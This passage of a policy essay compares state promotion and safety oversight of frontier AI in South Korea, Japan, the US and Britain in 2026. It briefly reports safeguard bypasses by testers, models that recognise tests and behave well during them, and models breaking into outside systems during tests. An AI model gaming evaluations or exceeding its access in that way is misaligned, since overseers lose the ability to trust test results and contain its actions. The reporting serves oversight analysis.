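The science ministry can order a company to correct a breach or suspend what it is doing. But fines are capped at 30 million won (about $22,000), according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. That is less than a thousandth of what the ministry spends on renting chips for one team. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says the ministry is generally putting off investigations and fines for at least a year, except for serious harm such as deaths or human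 rights violations.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the ministry deliberately neutralised the law, and quotes promises in official documents of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government added the word "Strategy" to the name of the National AI Committee, the main body overseeing the law. A milder explanation is that the rules aren't finished. Haggard and McKinney (2026), in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, describe the act as a frame whose practical details the ministry will still be working out in 2027. Fining companies for breaking unfinished rules would be unfair, but delaying investigations also means that the ministry learns less about what is going wrong.

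Some legislators want the AI Basic Act to go further. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend it, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety and manage them separately. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.

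### One ministry, several jobs

South Korea's science ministry chooses and funds the national developers, buys chips for them and promotes the use of their models. The same ministry writes the guidelines under the AI Basic Act, decides when to investigate, and can order a suspension. It also consults the competing companies on how to score the next round of the contest. This consultation probably produces better tests, but a company has little reason to ask for a safety test it might fail.

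The frontier project would deepen this conflict between promoting AI and regulating it. Ryu wants the state to hold shares so that the public benefits from the returns. If the ministry then made the company delay a dangerous model, it would reduce the value of its own investment. South Korea took nuclear regulation away from its science ministry in 2011, but it has not done the same for AI.

The AI Safety Institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, not the ministry itself. The parent body is government-funded and develops its own technology. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reports that only six people at the safety institute run technical tests on AI models. The safety institute has a 2026 budget of 8.9 billion won ($7 million) and five servers with AI chips, two of them rented. Lee Jeong-heon, the ruling-party legislator who obtained these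 figures, thinks this isn't enough to test the largest models properly, and wants the safety institute to control its own budget and appointments.

The institute also can't require companies to show it a model. Kim Myung-joo told an interviewer that companies don't let his staff in just because the staff want to run a test, and that the institute still has to secure a right of access. It can't approve or stop a release either, so it gives its findings to companies and the government, which decide what to do.

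Enforcement of the rules on high-impact AI is also thinly staffed. All eight employees who handle these rules at the National Information Society Agency have other duties, according to *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"* (최, 2026).

### 224 won for every won spent on safety

South Korea, unusually, has figures that allow a direct comparison between spending on AI promotion and spending on safety. Lee Ju-hee, another ruling-party legislator, obtained them from the science ministry, and 박 (2026) published them in October in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. For 2027, the ministry proposed 6.149 trillion won for models, computing and data, and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust, including testing, ethics and work against deepfakes. The ratio is 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024.

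The ratio somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because chips are expensive and safety tests need fewer of them. Without the 3.85 trillion won for new chips, it falls to about 84 to 1. There is also no correct ratio. The trend is harder to excuse, because the safety budget grew by 36 per cent in a year while spending on performance and infrastructure grew by 116 per cent. Safety funding therefore grew with the programme, as supporters of state direction would expect, but it fell further behind other spending while the government was trying to catch up with foreign rivals.

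The National Assembly approved the ministry's total AI budget of 9.4 trillion won on 2 December 2026, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). It isn't yet clear how much of that will go to safety. After Lee's criticism, the ministry promised to announce safety measures in December, Edaily reported in *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표* (2026). Her intervention is a good example of outside pressure, since a legislator made the ministry's own figures a public issue.

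### Japan's promotion law

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 sets national goals and creates an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister. It leaves crime, privacy and copyright largely to existing laws and has no binding safety requirements for developers. Ministries fill in the details through guidance that companies are expected, but not legally required, to follow.

Guidance can be effective in Japan, where companies often depend on a ministry's goodwill. But it can fail if officials don't test the results, as happened with Chisso's treatment plant. It may also have less influence on an American developer that needs nothing from a Japanese ministry.

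The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan under the act in December 2025, soon after Sanae Takaichi became prime minister. Buzna sees the plan as a sign that Japan is relying on widespread use of AI to cope with an ageing population and slow productivity growth. Only about a quarter of Japanese companies actively use AI. That gives the government an incentive to push for faster adoption, but perhaps also a reason to care about safety, because cautious companies are more likely to adopt products they trust.

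In addition to the $65 billion package of 2024, Japan's economy ministry (METI) subsidises computing for domestic companies that build foundation models. The total public funding for domestic models is unknown.

METI also has close ties to the AI Safety Institute, which the Japanese government set up in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. METI oversees that agency, though other ministries also take part in the institute's work. Unlike the nuclear inspectors who once belonged to METI, the institute cannot license or forbid anything, so the main danger is that it will lack influence or choose convenient subjects to test.

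The Basic Plan promises to expand Japan's institute, which already evaluates frontier models. According to figures from Lee Jeong-heon's office, it has 31 staff and plans to have 60 in 2026 and eventually about 200, roughly the present size of Britain's institute. A supplementary budget raised its funding to the equivalent of more than 80 billion won ($59 million), about nine times what South Korea's institute receives. Lee was arguing for more money in South Korea and had reason to choose striking comparisons, and the staff figures may not count the same kinds of job, but the difference in funding is still large.

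| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Money for development | 6.1 trillion won ($4.6 billion) proposed for models, computing and data in 2027 | $65 billion package of 2024 for data centres, supercomputers and chips; amount for domestic models unknown |
| Money for safety | 27.4 billion won ($20 million) proposed for 2027 | More than 80 billion won ($59 million) for the safety institute; total unknown |
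| Legal power to stop a system | The science ministry can issue suspension and corrective orders | None in the AI act; existing laws for particular sectors still apply |
| Host of the safety institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under METI |
| Staff of the safety institute | Six technical testers; total unknown | 31, with 60 planned for 2026 and about 200 later |
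| Incident reporting | Public portal planned for early 2027; whether developers must report each incident is unknown | No duty on developers in the AI act; voluntary arrangements unknown |

The development figures cover different periods and purposes, so they don't show which country spends more each year. South Korea has stronger legal powers, but Japan has invested more in people with the expertise to judge when such powers should be used.

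### Will safety sell abroad?

Haggard and McKinney, both former American diplomats, see a reason to expect improvement. They observe that South Korea and Japan have staked their national strategies on domestic AI, so officials will resist a safety proposal that looks like a foreign constraint. They expect the same proposal to support those strategies if it makes Korean and Japanese AI "exportable and trusted". They insist that this is a genuine common interest, not just clever presentation.

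They are probably right about the officials. Kim Myung-joo says a Korean test should not be another burden on companies, and he wants foreign governments to accept its results so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in every country. That argument is much easier to make to an industry ministry than the case for a longer delay before release.

Foreign buyers may not pay for safety, because they have to be able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Suppose buyers pay 20 more for a model that passes a safety test, and making a model safe costs its developer 5 per sale. If 90 per cent of safe models pass but so do 70 per cent of unsafe ones, making a model safe raises its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That is worth 4 per sale, which is less than it costs. If only 30 per cent of unsafe models pass, making a model safe is worth 12 per sale, which more than covers the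 cost. A model that can recognise a test and behave well during it makes the test less informative, and so reduces the reward for real safety.

Some evidence suggests that buyers could get better information. In July 2026, the American government's testing centre examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for its usefulness in cyberattacks, biological risks and the strength of its safeguards. The United States publishes such results, so buyers can compare a developer's claims with an outside test. South Korea's institute has studied the safety of AI agents with researchers in Singapore. It has also found that a model's results can differ between English and Korean, so a good result in one language may not hold in another.

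Kim also wants private companies to carry out specialised tests, and some already do. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) describes Selectstar, a Korean company that looks for weaknesses in AI services that businesses use. A market for testing could help buyers, provided the testers don't depend on developers who want a pass, a lesson South Korea learned from the forged certificates for its nuclear reactors.

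The market gives developers less encouragement to work on safety. Chinese open-weight models, which South Korea's frontier project hopes to match, have found many users abroad even though their developers seldom publish safety results. Buyers seem to care more about ability and price than about safety. Haggard and McKinney mention no sale that a Korean or Japanese developer won because its model was safer. They point out that the two countries make memory chips and silicon wafers that the AI industry can't do without, but customers who buy memory chips have no particular reason to ask whether Korean chatbots are safe.

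A country that depends on exports also has to consider what its trading partners want from its safety rules, whether stricter or weaker. The Disruptive Competition Project reports that the Korean law's computing threshold, local representative requirement and provision for on-site inspections raised concerns about the effect on foreign developers, especially American ones. Korean legislators responded by proposing to delay parts of the law.

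On procurement, Korean companies and academics are asking for nearly the opposite of export discipline. Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, says the government should be the "first customer" for Korean AI, so that start-ups can build a sales record. A guaranteed buyer at home could help a good company find foreign customers later, but it could also keep a poor one in business.

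The government could still be a demanding customer. The safety institute has already helped assess AI systems before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly used them, and one of the summer's bills would require security reviews before public bodies adopt AI. The best opportunity is "AI for Everyone", a public service of chatbots and agents built on Korean models. It has a proposed 2027 budget of 250 billion won and could serve ten million people a day, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). The ministry could refuse to pay for any model the institute had not tested, and could publish the test results where foreign buyers could read them.

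## Government control of frontier AI in the United States, with Britain for comparison

Most of the companies that South Korea and Japan are trying to catch up with are private American firms, and no ministry tells them what to build. But during 2026 the US government punished one of them for limiting how the armed forces used its models, arranged to examine new models before release, forced two models off the market and persuaded six companies to promise outside audits. Officials gained a lot of control in a few months, but they added comparatively few people able to find dangerous faults in the models.

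### Support for the industry

The same government says on its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that the country intends to win the AI race. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The site highlights three presidential orders. One speeds up federal permits for data centres, and another promotes exports of American chips and models. The third set up the Genesis Mission, in which 15 federal agencies work with companies, universities and national laboratories to use AI in science.

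In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, paid for largely with subsidies it had already promised the company. A shareholder in a chipmaker gains when companies build more data centres, whether or not anyone has tested the models that run in them. AI companies want fast permits much as South Korean exporters once wanted cheap credit, but the 2025 order on data centres doesn't require model testing in return.

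### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

In early 2026, when Anthropic wouldn't lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Defense Department designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. The two have been fighting in court since. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party.

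The dispute did not add any testers, tests or ways to report faults. It may have reduced safety capacity a little, because a supplier's refusal is one of the few outside checks on military AI, and the designation made refusing riskier for the next company. The Pentagon's defenders can reasonably argue that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and that a supplier able to veto military decisions is dangerous. But if the government has the final say, someone inside it must be able to refuse an unsafe use, and the dispute did not give anyone that authority.

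### The June order on early access

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government's main response was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and told the government's personnel office to expand hiring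 of cybersecurity specialists.

This did add to the government's ability to find faults, but it was narrow and poorly funded. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. It also describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. A model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking might never count as "covered".

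Another weakness is that a company could use a powerful model in its own research for months before the government saw it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants developers to disclose any model with sufficiently advanced abilities, at any stage of development.

The order also disclaims any power to require a licence. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the order a framework for a workable system that only needs to be made compulsory. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have made it compulsory without an existing or new statute.

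According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. The agency's hackers probably understand the model's dangers better than almost anyone else in government. But an agency that relies on a model for attacks also has reason to keep it available and keep its faults secret.

Officials finished the detailed framework for early access in August but didn't publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published hacking test would help both hackers and companies that want to train their models to pass it. But Tech Policy Press argues that the government could publish the kinds of ability that make a model "covered", the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director decides.

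### Nineteen days without Fable

The administration used export controls to take two models off the market ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. The fullest account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in describing the fault as minor.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software. Before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round the safeguards and got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

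On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately and contained no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable returned on 1 July.

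It came back with a new Anthropic classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

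That verdict is odd, given that the government had just forced the product off the market. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. If so, the withdrawal protected almost nobody, because an attacker could have used another model.

The government might still have been right to act on 12 June, when it couldn't be sure that the bypass was minor. Officials who wait for a full explanation can act much too late, as they did at Minamata. But the US government had enough access to Fable, which its testers had been able to examine before release. It lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses on four points: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into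 an attack, and how easy they are to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first point.

Technical experts also seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists the officials who reportedly took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, mostly cabinet members and presidential aides. The head of CAISI held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and hired no experts, and called the result an "almost vibes-based system".

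The episode added to safety capacity. It showed that the government could stop a model within days, and it led to a correction. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access, provide staff and computing power to help them, and tell officials quickly about serious bypasses. Those promises could be more valuable than the new classifier, although Anthropic made them while the government could shut off its main product at any time.

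### Approval without published reasons

OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch. Nobody has published what officials were worried about or whether OpenAI changed the model during those twelve days.

Critics on both left and right call this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written by an early critic of the June order, argues that events have confirmed his view that the order is an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use the same secret process to favour a friendly company or demand changes to a model's output. It wants Congress to allow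 temporary restrictions on models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

Secrecy also makes faults harder to correct, because a developer that hears only that officials delayed a competitor's model can't check its own models for the same fault.

### The September accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and supervision by their boards. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

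The accord had no deadlines for its main goals until 3 December, when the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on four, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). So the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards for the controls those auditors will examine.

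Outside auditors could still be the year's most useful addition, because they might see models that the public can't. But the companies will hire them, and a similar arrangement in South Korea led to forged nuclear certificates. By early November the administration hadn't explained how it would check that companies kept their promises. It was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Members of Congress have drafted a bill that would require independent audits. Another bill would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious AI incidents reported to it.

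| Step in 2026 | Staff and tests | Reports of failure | Power to stop | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | None | None | None over unsafe models; refusing a military use became riskier for suppliers | None |
| June order | Classified hacking tests; wider hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Clearinghouse for software flaws | None on paper | Repairs to software that models might attack |
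| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos | Anthropic promised earlier access, staff and computing power | Anthropic promised quick warnings to officials | Used three days after launch | One new classifier |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Unknown | None published | Used informally | Unknown |
| September accord | Safety teams and outside auditors due by 31 December | No public reporting announced | None for the government | Left to companies and their boards |

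### CAISI's budget and independence

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, is the public body best placed to use this control to learn about the models. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, and since the autumn of 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests models under voluntary agreements and is the industry's main point of contact in government, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It can't demand a model or forbid a release.

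CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year for the work the government has given it, roughly what Britain already spends on its counterpart. It isn't clear how many people CAISI employs.

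The administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, even though its request for NIST's laboratories as a whole is below this year's budget (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The money would pay for tests of threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the first purpose listed is to speed up innovation, foreign adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance". CAISI would therefore have to promote the companies whose models it tests, a conflict that the United States tried to remove from nuclear power in 1974.

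CAISI has also lost leaders and some of its independence. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Stanciuc reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since. In the autumn, officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Supporters think the change could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Critics fear that the White House will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry.

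Nobody outside the government could easily tell if that happened, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Reports that it had been told to stop appeared in early June. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supports the NSA's role in testing, wrote to the White House asking officials to let publication continue as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. CAISI did examine Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, but foreign buyers can no longer rely on it for regular public comparisons.

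### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain built a much larger testing body without trying to build a frontier model of its own. In 2023 the government created a task force with £100 million and began recruiting researchers from AI companies and universities. The task force became the AI Safety Institute that November, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It now has roughly 200 staff. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and has joined with foreign governments, companies and charities to launch a £15 million fund for alignment research.

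It also publishes results that companies may not like. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they had examined. The time they needed to do so had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart, so the report also showed developers that their efforts to improve safeguards were having an effect.

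Britain's example suggests that a government can understand frontier models without building them, which weakens one argument for a national project. Britain's institute was among Fable's testers before the launch, although Britain owned no part of Anthropic and ran no competing programme. The United States could presumably have done the same, since it has more AI researchers and the cost is small compared with its defence budget.

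But the comparison has limits. Like CAISI, Britain's institute can't stop a release, and it depends on companies' consent. It also belongs to a government department that promotes AI, so Britain hasn't fully separated promotion from testing either. This conflict of interest may do less harm in Britain because most of the models the institute tests come from foreign companies, and flaws in those models don't embarrass British ministers.

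The British institute's work also depends on American policy. The ban of 12 June covered all foreign nationals, which presumably included British government testers. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Washington could deny the better-staffed institute access to the models that most need testing.

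### What the companies did on their own

American companies find and correct many faults without government orders. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards against misuse. It also decided to keep customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and lost some goodwill among customers as a result. Researchers at Amazon found the bypass that alarmed the government. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and attributed the incidents partly to the models' recklessness.

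Public criticism also sometimes changes company policy quickly. Anthropic planned not to tell users when Fable refused certain development-related requests and passed them to a weaker model. The AI community objected, and the company reversed its decision.

Companies are less reliable when safety requires them to fall behind competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Campaigners at the Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Competition makes the decision easy to explain, but a voluntary promise offers little protection if a company can drop it when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. The best American companies score higher than Chinese companies on safety indexes, but get poor grades for controlling very advanced systems.

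On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The law Amodei proposes would require a much longer wait.

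If the AI Futures Project's estimate of two or three days is right, the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by roughly one day for every two or three weeks it lasts. Even so, Anthropic accepted the delay without being required to by law and without waiting for an accident.

### Would the government have paused longer?

If the US government had owned and run the leading laboratories in 2026, it might have been more cautious. Officials withdrew Fable over a bypass that Anthropic considered trivial, and Politico reported that the company had earlier refused requests to withdraw it voluntarily. Anthropic also needed to please investors before selling shares, which a government doesn't need to do. A halt would also have achieved more if it covered every American laboratory and all their experiments. Each day of it might then have delayed dangerous capabilities by nearly a day,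 at least until foreign developers caught up.

But the government's actions in 2026 restricted who could use finished models, and didn't stop anyone from training a new one or using it for research. American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back before foreign users did. That order makes sense if the aim is to keep a powerful tool from adversaries, but much less sense if the concern is that the model might be uncontrollable. Some officials in the administration resisted even this limited restriction. According to Transformer, the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

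The government also wants to use these models. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The memorandum also requires the systems that agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A project's leaders would have to weigh that requirement against pressure from impatient users in the armed forces and the NSA, and from a president who describes AI as a race. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government sought fewer limits.

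The government would also have needed someone to tell it when to pause. Amazon found the bypass, and Anthropic decided on its November delay without waiting for a specific fault. A government whose $10 million testing centre had no permanent director would have struggled to do either. The Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. Ownership would have brought the laboratories' experts into the government, which might have solved this problem if they stayed and their new managers listened to them.

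Full government control would probably have slowed public releases without delaying development much more. That could be worse for safety than the present arrangement, because the government would be using the most capable models while fewer outsiders could examine them. This judgment applies to one administration in one unusual year. A different president, or an accident that frightened this one, could quickly change the conclusion, because Congress has written almost none of the present arrangement into law.
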